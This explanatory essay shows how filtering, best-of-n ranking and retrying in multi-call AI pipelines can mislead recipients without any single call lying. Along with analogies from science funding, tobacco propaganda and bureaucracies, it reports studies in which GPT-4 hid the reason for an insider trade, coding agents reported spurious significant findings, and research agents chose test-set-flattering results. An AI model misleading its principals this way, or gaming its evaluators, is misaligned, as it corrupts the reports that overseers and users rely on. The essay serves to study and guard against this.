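# How selection among innocent AI outputs can make a multi-call pipeline deceptive

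## What is a multi-call pipeline, and how could it mislead?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. Early products built on these models sent one request and showed the user the answer. Many current products send several requests, compare the outputs and show the user only what they select. This usually improves the answer, but sometimes the selection itself gives the user a false belief, even though no single request produced a lie.

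### The parts of a pipeline

A *call* is one request to a model and the output it returns. A *pipeline* is a program that makes several calls and decides which outputs to keep, pass on or discard. Researchers also use the term "compound AI systems", which *C-Evolve* (2025) defines as modular systems of one or more model calls, possibly combined with outside tools and joined by any control flow. Control flow means rules such as "if the test fails, try again". These rules, rather than any model, often determine what the user sees.

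A *candidate* is an output that the pipeline may keep or discard. The *evaluator* is whatever scores or accepts candidates. It may be a test suite (small programs that check whether code produces the expected results), a reward model (a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a text), a language model instructed to judge, or a person. The *recipient* is the person or system that reads and relies on the delivered result.

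Evaluators differ in how easily they accept bad candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes "oracle" verifiers from imperfect ones. A proof checker is an oracle because any mathematical proof it accepts is correct. Unit tests and model judges are imperfect because they sometimes accept a wrong or misleading candidate. This error is called a *false acceptance*.

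### Filtering, best-of-n and retrying

In *filtering*, the evaluator looks at each candidate separately and the pipeline keeps those that pass, which may be all of them or none. ByteDance's coding agent used a filter to drop every proposed code change that broke existing tests, before a model chose among the rest.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. It always returns an answer, because the evaluator only has to rank the candidates and doesn't need a pass mark. One of the systems in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) ranks answers in this way, and the prompt for its judge model includes the instruction "If all are wrong, pick the closest." The recipient of the chosen answer cannot tell whether it was picked from several good answers or several wrong ones.

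In *retrying*, the pipeline draws one candidate at a time and submits each to the evaluator. It delivers the first one that passes, or stops drawing if it reaches a limit first. The *attempt count* is the number of candidates the pipeline produced before settling on the one it delivered, and recipients seldom learn it.

Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, use all three operations. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide for its agent Claude Code advises users to supply a check, such as a test suite, so that the agent can run it, read the result and keep working until it passes. In one variant, a script stops the agent from finishing while the check fails, with an override after eight consecutive blocks. Each new attempt builds on the last failure, so the candidates are revisions rather than fresh draws. OpenAI's *Command line options* for its agent Codex lists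 a best-of-n setting of one to four attempts at the same task. The user can then be the evaluator. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invited users to pick the best approach themselves. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, chains the operations. It draws ten candidate edits to a codebase, each with a test, and refines them over at most eight rounds. It then uses the tests to narrow the ten to three and chooses one in a final step.

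Automated research systems select at more points still. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers. It discards ideas that resemble published work too closely, and it carries the best-performing version of its experiment from each stage into the next. In *Rehearse* (2026), another research system, a judge model uses twenty calls to compare every pair among five proposed changes, in both orders. The pipeline then runs real experiments on only the top-ranked proposals.

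Pipelines include selection because it improves their output. If a model writes correct code one time in three and the tests catch every error, a pipeline with enough retries will deliver correct code nearly every time. Selection can also improve claims about the world. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a pre-registered study, drew its hypotheses from two fully tabulated benchmarks, where researchers can check every claim exactly, and found that selection raised their truth. Human selection need not distort results either. Lu and colleagues filtered The AI Scientist's outputs by hand before submitting three manuscripts to a workshop, and they disclosed the filtering. They selected for fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. None of these criteria favors flattering results, and the one manuscript that reviewers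 scored above the acceptance threshold reported a negative finding.

Trouble starts when the property that the evaluator rewards comes apart from what the recipient takes the result to mean.

### The checkout page

A company redesigns the checkout page of its online shop. For a month it shows the new page to a random half of its visitors and the old page to the rest. The new page has no effect on sales, so any difference in sales between the two halves is due to chance. A manager, who does not know this, gives the data to a pipeline and asks whether the new page raised sales.

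1. Twenty calls each analyse the data. Each chooses a method that a competent analyst could defend. One compares revenue per visitor and another the number of orders. A third leaves out the first week, while customers were getting used to the page, and a fourth looks only at returning customers. Eighteen find nothing conclusive. Two find a rise that clears the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, which means that chance alone would produce so large a difference at most one time in twenty.
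2. A filter drops the eighteen inconclusive analyses. The manager asked a question, and "the data do not settle it" looks like a failure to answer.
3. A ranker compares the two that remain and picks the clearer one: among returning customers on mobile phones, revenue per visitor was 6 per cent higher with the new page.
4. A last call receives that analysis and writes it up accurately, with the customer group, the size of the difference and the significance level.

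The manager concludes that the new page works, and keeps it. Every sentence in the report is true, and the calls in step 1 made no mistakes. A 5 per cent threshold is designed to let through a false alarm in about one analysis in twenty when there is no real effect. These analyses share their data, so their false alarms would tend to cluster. But the manager didn't know how many analyses had been run or what the others found. If the report had opened with "eighteen of twenty reasonable analyses found nothing", the same 6 per cent would have looked like noise.

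The programmer built in only a preference for definite answers over indefinite ones, which most people who commission an analysis would ask for. The pipeline does not favor good news. If chance had gone the other way, the same steps would have reported an equally clear fall in sales.

The example is invented, but Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome, then asked coding agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The share of runs that reported a statistically significant result ranged from 54 to 98 per cent across four frontier agents. An agent using the model GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. In a companion experiment, the researchers built in a real effect, a rise in employment of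 9.6 percentage points. The same agent reported a significant result in all 99 datasets, and this time the findings mostly replicated, with its analyses detecting an effect again in 98 per cent of fresh datasets. A reader who sees only the agent's reports would therefore see significant results almost as often when the programme has no effect as when it has one.

These agents differ from the checkout pipeline in two ways. A single agent both searched and chose, and the word "compelling" in its prompt pushed it towards finding something, although it was also told to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The experiment therefore shows how strong the effect of selection can be in current agents, but not how often a neutrally worded request would trigger it.

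### Favoured errors and unrepresentative truths

Selection can mislead by two routes, and they call for different defences.

In the *favoured errors* route, the delivered result is wrong, and it was selected because the error made it look like a success. In a variation on the example, a call joins two tables incorrectly and counts some of the new page's orders twice. The bug is unintentional, but it produces a large, very clear apparent rise in sales, so the filter keeps the analysis and the ranker puts it first. If the bug had instead double-counted a few of the old page's orders and blurred the comparison, the analysis would have been inconclusive and the filter would have discarded it. Both kinds of bug occur, but the manager sees only results affected by the kind that makes an effect look clear.

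The clearest example comes from software. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger sets of hidden tests, which some of them failed. Weaker models need more retries to produce a program that passes, and a larger share of their programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. Those tests had gaps, so retrying until a program passed could select a wrong one, even though nobody wrote it to fool the tests.

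In the *unrepresentative truths* route, the pipeline delivers a correct result that still gives a false picture because it is not typical of what the pipeline found. The original checkout example is of this kind. Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate the statistical problem with a minimum wage study in which an agent could examine either teenagers or adults. If the agent looks at the data and reports on whichever group shows the larger response, the reported significance level is generally no longer valid. This is true even if the agent describes the analysis accurately, carries it out correctly, and does not deliberately search for a favourable result.

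Rerunning the analysis will often expose a favoured error, such as the doubled orders, which can then be corrected. It will not expose an unrepresentative truth, because the same data gives the same 6 per cent. Only fresh data, or a record of the analyses that the pipeline dropped, would reveal the problem. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed scientific questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and had each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. The two groups reached different and often opposite conclusions from identical data. Yet 137 of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 that they examined. Unlike the calls in the checkout example, these agents had a side to favour, but reviewers would face the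 same difficulty in either case. Each agent's analysis took about fifteen minutes and cost about $1.68, so a pipeline could run twenty for roughly $34.

Research pipelines already contain selection steps that favour flattering results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two such systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system sets of five candidate experiments and reversed the scores on the test set, the data held back for a final, one-time check, so that the worst candidate in training had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49 per cent of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Luo and colleagues looked separately for deliberate misuse of metrics and found no evidence of it.

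### A model that aims to mislead

The more familiar worry about AI deception is that a single model will produce a falsehood because the falsehood serves some end. In a well-known experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as an investment manager and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its fictional superior. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, questions whether the aim was the model's own, since the prompt supplied the role and the pressure. Either way, the misleading statement is in one identifiable output, which a more honest model would not have produced.

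Neither route through a pipeline works like that. If every model in the checkout example were incapable of lying, the manager would still receive the same report. Tests of individual calls would also miss the deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, counts silence as concealment only if the withheld fact was material and the model knew it. It also doesn't fault a model for relying on a corrupted tool result if the model had no reason to recognise the corruption. By those criteria the last call in the checkout pipeline is innocent, because its input contained one analysis and no trace of the other nineteen. If that call had received the full log, the same report could count as concealment. Whether any call can be at fault therefore depends partly on how the programmer divided the information among the calls.

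### A working definition

*System-level deception* means misleading results that a pipeline produces systematically because of how it selects among outputs, though no call aims to produce them. A result is misleading if it tends to leave the recipient with a false belief, whether or not its sentences are true. The word "deception" is disputed here. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for outputs produced with an intent to mislead, while Park and colleagues require only that false beliefs be systematically induced in pursuit of something other than the truth.

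The definition excludes errors due to chance alone. If one call analyses the checkout data once and finds a false rise by chance, the manager is just as wrong, but selection did not cause the error. To tell the cases apart, one can run the pipeline on many questions with known answers, then run it again with the selection steps replaced by a random draw from the candidates. For a page with no effect, a random draw from sound analyses reports a significant change about one time in twenty. If the full pipeline reports one far more often, the excess comes from selection.

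## How do organisations pass on favourable reports without anyone lying?

Economists and philosophers of science have long studied this kind of effect in human institutions, where the candidates are studies, estimates or staff reports, and the evaluator is a funder, a journalist or a manager. Some of the distortion comes from selection and some from people adjusting what they report. Only the effect of selection carries over directly to a pipeline of innocent calls.

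### Funding that follows flattering methods

In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats, to prevent heart attacks. The reasoning seemed sound because irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a randomised trial, reported that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

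Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, ask how competent researchers came to support such a treatment. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to tell whether one of these drugs worked. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years and is expensive. Others, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group. With that money its members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the advisory panels of the US drug regulator. Counting heartbeats gradually became the default method, even for researchers with no industry money.

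Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after he took industry funding. A colleague, R. A. Winkle, was also an enthusiast at first, but then saw signs of deadly side effects and started testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. They could choose whom to pay, so they didn't need to change anyone's mind.

A sceptic might reply that the money must have influenced the researchers, perhaps without their noticing. Holman and Bruner answer with a simulation in which it cannot. They adapt a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which 20 scientists compare two options. Here the options are no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. In each round every scientist tests the option that he or she currently thinks better, shares the results with colleagues, and revises his or her beliefs by Bayes'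 rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Holman and Bruner then add differences in method, funding and turnover:

- **Method.** Each scientist records successes with the drug at a personal rate, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true 45 per cent. Someone who counts heartbeats instead of deaths would have a high rate. Rates for no treatment vary in the same way.
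- **Funding.** A company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose rate for the drug exceeds a threshold, which is 48 per cent in one set of runs.
- **Turnover.** In about one round in fifty, a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing scientist, and the chance of copying any one of them is proportional to how many trials that scientist runs.

In these simulations, scientists start with 50 to 100 trials a round. If the company adds 100, an average scientist goes from 75 to 175 and becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer. The flattering method therefore spreads through the community even though no scientist changes method. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better option. When all the scientists used the same method, the company's money had no such effect, because the company had no methods to choose between.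 Differences in method also caused some errors without any funding, so selection accounts for only part of them.

Independent funding can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner simulated a public agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, the community became less reliable. Suppose two scientists each run 60 trials. The company funds 20 more for the one whose method makes the drug look better, who now runs 80 and qualifies for public money as well. The other gets nothing from either source. The agency has no preference for the drug, but it rewards productivity, which the company's money has already raised. When the agency left company-funded trials out of its count, its funding significantly improved the community's reliability. In the real history, many industry-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

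A second evaluator in a pipeline can fail in the same way. Suppose the first evaluator decides which candidates get more work, and the second favours candidates that look thorough. The second will tend to confirm the first one's choices, even if its criterion is neutral, because the extra work makes those candidates look more thorough.

This is an example of the *favoured errors* route. Counting heartbeats was a mistake that survived because it made the drugs look successful. The simulation shows that selection of honest researchers can produce such a result, but not how often it does. Although the researchers were innocent, the companies that selected them had a financial interest in favourable results.

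### Genuine results, selectively shared

The drug companies changed which research took place, but a selector can mislead the public without touching the research at all. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) shows this in its study of the American tobacco industry, which in the 1950s set out to create doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. Part of the industry's strategy was *selective sharing*, which meant finding and publicising independent studies that happened to suit it. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising such studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

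In the simulation, scientists again compare two options, but this time the new option really is better. It might succeed 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the old one. Policymakers run no experiments. They start sceptical and update on what they hear from a few scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on only those that favour the old option. In many runs, the scientists correctly settled on the new option while the policymakers became nearly certain that the old one was better, even though every result they received was genuine.

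The propagandist uses real results that point the wrong way by chance. If each experiment has ten patients and the new treatment works for 55 per cent of people, about 26 per cent of experiments will have fewer than five successes and so point the wrong way. Twenty scientists who all test the treatment will produce about five such results in every round. A policymaker who listens to two of the scientists hears two results a round that are right on average, along with about five from the propagandist that all point the wrong way.

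Doubling the number of scientists can make the policymaker easier to mislead, because the propagandist then has about ten misleading results a round to share while the policymaker still listens to only two scientists. Larger experiments are much less likely to point the wrong way. About 13 per cent do with 100 patients each, but fewer than one in a thousand do with 1,000. Weatherall and colleagues found that the propagandist had almost no influence when experiments were large enough. Policymakers were also harder to mislead when they consulted more scientists, or when the new option was much better than the old.

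The industry also funded its own studies and published only the convenient ones. In the simulation, the propagandist did best by making each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run a single study, but it would almost certainly favour the better treatment and leave nothing worth publishing. The propagandist could instead run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which the better treatment failed. The checkout pipeline took a step in this direction when it moved from all visitors to returning customers on mobile phones, since results from smaller groups vary more.

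A propagandist wants to mislead, so this case fits the definition of system-level deception less well than the next one. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result from each side in every round. The US Fairness Doctrine set a similar rule for broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, requiring balanced coverage of controversial topics, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. The simulation compared the fair journalist with one who reports two results at random and one who reports everything. Fair reporting never left policymakers with more accurate beliefs than the alternatives, and often left them with much less accurate ones. The same comparison with random reporting can separate selection from chance in a pipeline.

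The fair journalist did less damage than the propagandist. Policymakers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but much more slowly. An innocent selection rule can therefore mislead, but how much depends on how far the rule departs from a representative sample. All these policymakers take each result at face value, without considering why it reached them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real readers might protect themselves by allowing for the possibility that someone has filtered the evidence.

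Selective sharing belongs to the *unrepresentative truths* route, and the tobacco industry provided an especially pure example. It supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research had shown that asbestos causes lung cancer. This true finding helped the industry by drawing attention to causes of cancer other than smoking.

### The best estimate disappoints

Selection can also mislead the person who does the selecting. Suppose three departments each propose a project and honestly estimate its value. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, with no tendency either way. The director picks the project with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high. Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, described how projects chosen this way in organisations turn out worse on average than their estimates, even if nobody exaggerates.

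Smith and Winkler (2006) formalised the point in *The optimizer's curse*. If three projects are each worth exactly £1 million and the estimates typically miss by £100,000 (one standard deviation), the highest estimate will average about £1,085,000. The director in this example has seen all three estimates, so a result can mislead even when no discards are hidden. But hiding them makes the error harder to correct, because the size of the overestimate depends on how many rivals the winner beat, and a board that sees only the winning proposal doesn't know that number.

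Choosing the project with the highest estimate may still be right, because when projects really differ in value, it is usually a better bet than one picked at random. The mistake is to believe the estimate itself. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in practice means moving extreme ones back towards what was expected beforehand.

### Reports that climb a hierarchy

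In a large organisation, people at several levels select what to pass on before information reaches the top. Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials inevitably distort what they pass up to their superiors, and that under common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. Officials at the top may then get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions.

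Suppose a construction company's sites send in 1,000 reports, 200 of work on schedule and 800 of work running late. The reports go through four levels of managers before reaching the chief executive, and managers have time to pass on only some of the reports they receive. At each level, without altering any, they pass on 90 per cent of the favourable reports but only 60 per cent of the unfavourable ones, perhaps because they need to check bad news first.

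| Stage | On schedule | Late | Share on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the sites | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one level | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| After two levels | 162 | 288 | 36% |
| After three levels | 146 | 173 | 46% |
| After four levels | 131 | 104 | 56% |

About 235 reports reach the chief executive, and most of them say that work is on schedule, although four in five of the original site reports said it was behind schedule. Each level multiplies the ratio of favourable to unfavourable reports by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. That is a mild preference, but over four levels it multiplies the ratio by about five.

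The distortion comes from the difference between the two rates, not from the loss of reports. If every manager passed on 60 per cent of both kinds, only about 130 reports would reach the top, but about 20 per cent of them would still say that work was on schedule. A post on Econlib about experts in bureaucracies describes a more neutral loss, in which details disappear because each layer has to summarise and translate technical language. The reports become vaguer but not necessarily more favourable. According to the post, organisations put up with this because a large staff gathers far more information than one person could.

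Screening can also improve the reports that reach the top. Suppose that managers pass on 90 per cent of accurate reports and 60 per cent of careless ones, whether the news is good or bad. By the same arithmetic, the ratio of accurate to careless reports rises fivefold. A pipeline with several filters benefits in the same way if its evaluators detect errors.

The calculation assumes that each manager makes a fresh judgment. If all four consistently applied the same rule, the first would drop everything the rule rejects and the other three would drop nothing. This is what happens in a pipeline that runs the same deterministic test suite four times, whereas a pipeline that uses four different judge models with a shared preference is closer to the case in the table.

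Downs's remedy was to keep extra channels that bypass the middle levels, even though they look wasteful. If the chief executive read 20 site reports chosen at random, about 16 would say that work was late, and the discrepancy would be obvious.

### What the cases share

All of these cases start with variation. Scientists use different methods, small experiments give different answers, estimates err in different directions, and some sites run late while others don't. A selector then favours some of the variants for a reason that has little to do with whether they are accurate or typical, and a reader treats the selected ones as a fair sample. In most of these cases the reader never sees what the selector dropped. The director with three estimates sees all three but fails to allow for the effect of selecting among them.

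The checkout pipeline has the same structure, and its selector is a filter that keeps definite answers. The comparison also suggests that a pipeline will be safe from the problem if repeated calls return essentially the same answer, because the evaluator then has as little to choose from as the drug company had in a community with a single method.

### Employees who anticipate the verdict

Selection alone doesn't fully explain favourable reports in a real organisation, because people notice what gets rewarded. The economist Gordon Tullock made this objection to the idea that a hierarchy distils the truth as reports move upwards. According to Mises Wire's summary of his book *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, officials gain favour by pleasing their superiors, so they may have little incentive to pass on the most accurate account. Many of the reports Downs had in mind would therefore be slanted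 before any manager screened them.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees can have a reason to slant their reports even if the boss wants the truth. The blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model, in which a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can investigate, and harder work gives a more accurate answer. The boss wants to reward that work but can check the answer only against his own rougher estimate, so he pays more when the two are close. An employee who can guess the boss's estimate then has a reason to shift her answer towards it. If her measurements point to 10 and she thinks the boss expects 14, she may report 12.

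Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can induce an employee both to work hard and to report truthfully. This dispute is about how to pay people who respond to incentives, and there are no such people in a simple pipeline.

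Suppose a pipeline sends the same prompt to a model twenty times. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, do not change between calls, and no call sees what happened to earlier outputs. The evaluator therefore affects which outputs the pipeline keeps, but not what the calls write. Replacing the evaluator with a random draw would remove the bias due to selection. It would not help a firm of yes men, because their reports are already slanted before anyone selects among them.

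Human organisations therefore make selection look more powerful than it is by itself. Holman and Bruner's simulation is a better guide than Downs's bureaucracy because the simulated scientists never respond to the company's wishes. But newcomers in the simulation copy the methods of productive colleagues, so selection in one round changes what the community produces in the next, which doesn't happen with independent calls.

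In many pipelines, however, the calls can pick up what the evaluator favours. The AI Scientist carries the best version of its experiment into the next stage, much as a productive researcher's methods pass to students. Claude Code reads the result of a failed check before it tries again, so it can learn within a single task what passes the check. Gunsilius and colleagues put the preference into the prompt when they asked their agents for a "compelling" finding. Developers can also train a model on outputs that an evaluator selected, which builds the evaluator's preferences into the weights. To rule out anticipation, the weights must therefore be fixed, the calls must receive no hint of what the evaluator favours, and earlier training must not have taught the model to guess it.

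### The discarded reports

Organisations have one safeguard that pipelines lack, which is that people whose work a selector rejects can object, publish elsewhere or talk to the reader directly. In the antiarrhythmic case, many of the industry-funded researchers later played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. In a pipeline, a discarded output can't reach its recipient unless the programmer provides another route.

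A pipeline can keep a complete record, which an organisation can rarely do. The site manager who decides not to mention a delay leaves no document, and a company that declines to fund a study leaves no results to recover. In a pipeline, every candidate exists as text before the evaluator judges it, so a program can store it with its score and the reason for any rejection. Investigators can then compare the delivered results with a random sample of everything the calls produced, a comparison that Weatherall and colleagues could make only in a simulation.

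The record protects the recipient only if it affects what the recipient reads. The checkout pipeline could have stored all eighteen inconclusive analyses and still sent the manager the same report.

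## When do filtering and ranking favour misleading outputs?

A selection step makes misleading results more common only if the evaluator favours misleading candidates over sound ones, meaning all candidates that are not misleading. Whether a filter does this depends on two pass rates: f, the share of misleading candidates that pass, and t, the share of sound candidates that pass.

### The filter rule

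Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are misleading. Its filter favours definite answers, and many sound candidates are hedged, so 80 per cent of the misleading ones pass (f = 0.8) but only 50 per cent of the sound ones do (t = 0.5). That leaves 80 misleading candidates and 450 sound ones, which raises the misleading share from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the number of misleading candidates for each sound one:

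odds after filtering = odds before filtering × f/t

In the example, the odds that a candidate is misleading start at 1/9. The filter multiplies them by f/t, which is 1.6, so they rise to about 0.18, a misleading share of 15 per cent. Two more filters with the same pass rates, each judging independently, would each multiply the odds by 1.6 again. About 51 misleading candidates and 112 sound ones would survive all three filters, a misleading share of 31 per cent.

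A filter with f = 0.2 and t = 0.9 keeps 20 misleading candidates and 810 sound ones, so the misleading share falls from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Filtering lowers the misleading share whenever t is larger than f, even if the evaluator makes many mistakes. Most people who build a filter choose an evaluator for which this holds.

An evaluator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its filter helps. One that accepted everything in this pool would judge 900 of the 1,000 candidates correctly, but the filter would change nothing because f and t would both be 1. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses verifier gain: the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct before filtering. It is positive exactly when t exceeds f. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, the gain was largest when a model judged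 answers from a different model family and smallest when it judged its own. It was also larger on mathematical and logical tasks than on others. The models often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, so the misconception that produced a wrong answer could also lead a model to accept it.

The pass rates also depend on the question. In the checkout example, the new page had no effect, so the false alarms were misleading and the inconclusive analyses were sound. The filter passed every false alarm (f = 1) and no inconclusive analysis (t = 0), so everything it accepted was misleading, however rare false alarms were among the candidates. If the page had raised sales, the same filter would have kept the analyses that detected the rise and dropped those that missed it.

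For a given question, drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes the filter, but it doesn't change the share of passing candidates that are right. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if a pipeline delivers a random passing candidate, its chance of being right is the product of these two quantities, so the share that are right sets a ceiling. Imperfect selection can still be much better than none. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27 per cent of the time. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts raised that to about 43 per cent, although the attempts included at least one correct answer for 98 per cent of the problems.

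### Filters that make the same mistakes

The figure of 31 per cent after three filters assumes that the filters make mistakes independently, but real judges don't. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fooled at least six of eight model judges.

Shared mistakes can make extra filters useless or harmful, depending on which mistakes the filters share. Suppose we run three copies of the good filter, with f = 0.2 and t = 0.9. If their mistakes were independent, the misleading share would fall to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose every copy passes the same 20 misleading candidates and rejects a new random tenth of the sound candidates it receives. The number of sound candidates then falls from 810 after the first filter to 729 after the second and 656 after the third. The misleading share ends at 3.0 per cent, slightly higher than after one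 filter.

Letting the judges vote avoids this loss, because a sound candidate no longer has to please all of them. But a vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. According to Iyengar, a majority vote does worse than a single judge exactly when it multiplies the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than the pass rate of correct ones. Suppose that 25 of the 100 misleading candidates are persuasive enough to fool any judge 80 per cent of the time, and the other 75 fool nobody. Each judge passes a sound candidate 90 per cent of the time. One judge accepts 20 misleading candidates and 810 sound ones on average. A very large panel accepts all 25 persuasive ones and all 900 sound ones, so the misleading share rises from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. That increase is small compared with the benefit of recovering 90 sound candidates, and in other cases the vote both lowers the misleading share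 and recovers sound candidates. Real judges met Iyengar's condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### The best of a hundred

Best-of-n has no pass mark, but it behaves like a filter whose pass mark rises with n, since the winner has to beat more rivals. The effect is easiest to see if each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

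Suppose quality and error both follow a bell curve, vary by the same amount, and have nothing to do with each other. Measured in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate, the winner then looks like this:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

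A candidate wins by being good, by being lucky with the evaluator, or most often by some of each. When quality and evaluator error vary equally, they contribute equally to a high score. The best score among 100 candidates is then about 3.5 standard deviations (of quality) above average, and half of that difference is error.

The winner's typical quality of 1.8 is still a large improvement on a random draw, and it keeps growing with n. But about one candidate in 26 is that good, whereas only about one in 5,000 would reach a true quality of 3.5. Selection therefore helps a recipient who sees only the answer, but one who also sees the score and believes it will overestimate the answer's quality, by more and more as n grows.

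This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler described the same effect, the *optimizer's curse*, for managers choosing among projects. It weakens when the options really differ, though less quickly than they first reported. In their original simulation of three options, each one standard deviation of error better than the next, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.22 standard deviations on average. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced that figure with 0.54 because the simulation had been faulty. The highest estimate still belonged to the best option 73 per cent of the time.

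The share of the winner's lead that is due to error depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. In the bell-curve model, this share is the variance of the errors divided by the total variance of the scores. If the variance of quality is three times the variance of error, a quarter of the lead is error. If the candidates don't differ in quality at all, the whole lead is error. This was the case in the checkout example, because the page had no effect and every analysis was measuring the same zero.

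A recipient who knew both variances could correct the score. With equal variances, halving the winner's lead over the average gives the right answer on average for any n. But the recipient usually knows neither variance and doesn't have the discarded scores, which would help to estimate the spread.

### Rare but very large errors

In the table, quality keeps rising because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when such errors are less rare because the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns, for example, tend to be heavy-tailed.

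A candidate that scores 10 when the average is 0 might be an excellent candidate that the evaluator overrated (quality 5, error 5) or an average one that it badly misjudged (quality 0, error 10). If quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first case is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two deviations of 5 are much more probable than one of 10. Suppose instead that the errors follow a heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) while quality still follows the bell curve. An error of 10 is then only about 14 times rarer than an error of 5, but a quality of 5 is still very improbable. The second case becomes about 20,000 times as likely as the first, so the score of 10 is mainly evidence that the evaluator has made a mistake.

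Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, and quality is not, the average quality of accepted candidates returns to that of the whole pool as the pass mark rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. If the errors are still independent but have very thin tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates grows without limit as the pass mark rises.

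In a cruder model, the evaluator from the table misreads one candidate in 200, at random, and gives it an unbeatable score. With 10 candidates, this only lowers the winner's average quality from 1.1 to 1.0. Average quality peaks at about 1.25 with around 40 candidates. With 100 candidates it falls back to 1.1, because the pool contains a misread candidate about 40 per cent of the time. With 1,000, the pool almost certainly contains one, and the winner is no better than a random draw.

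Errors that are independent of quality can remove the benefit of selection, but they don't make the winner worse, on average, than a random draw, because better candidates still have at least as good a chance of winning as worse ones. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if its errors depend on quality.

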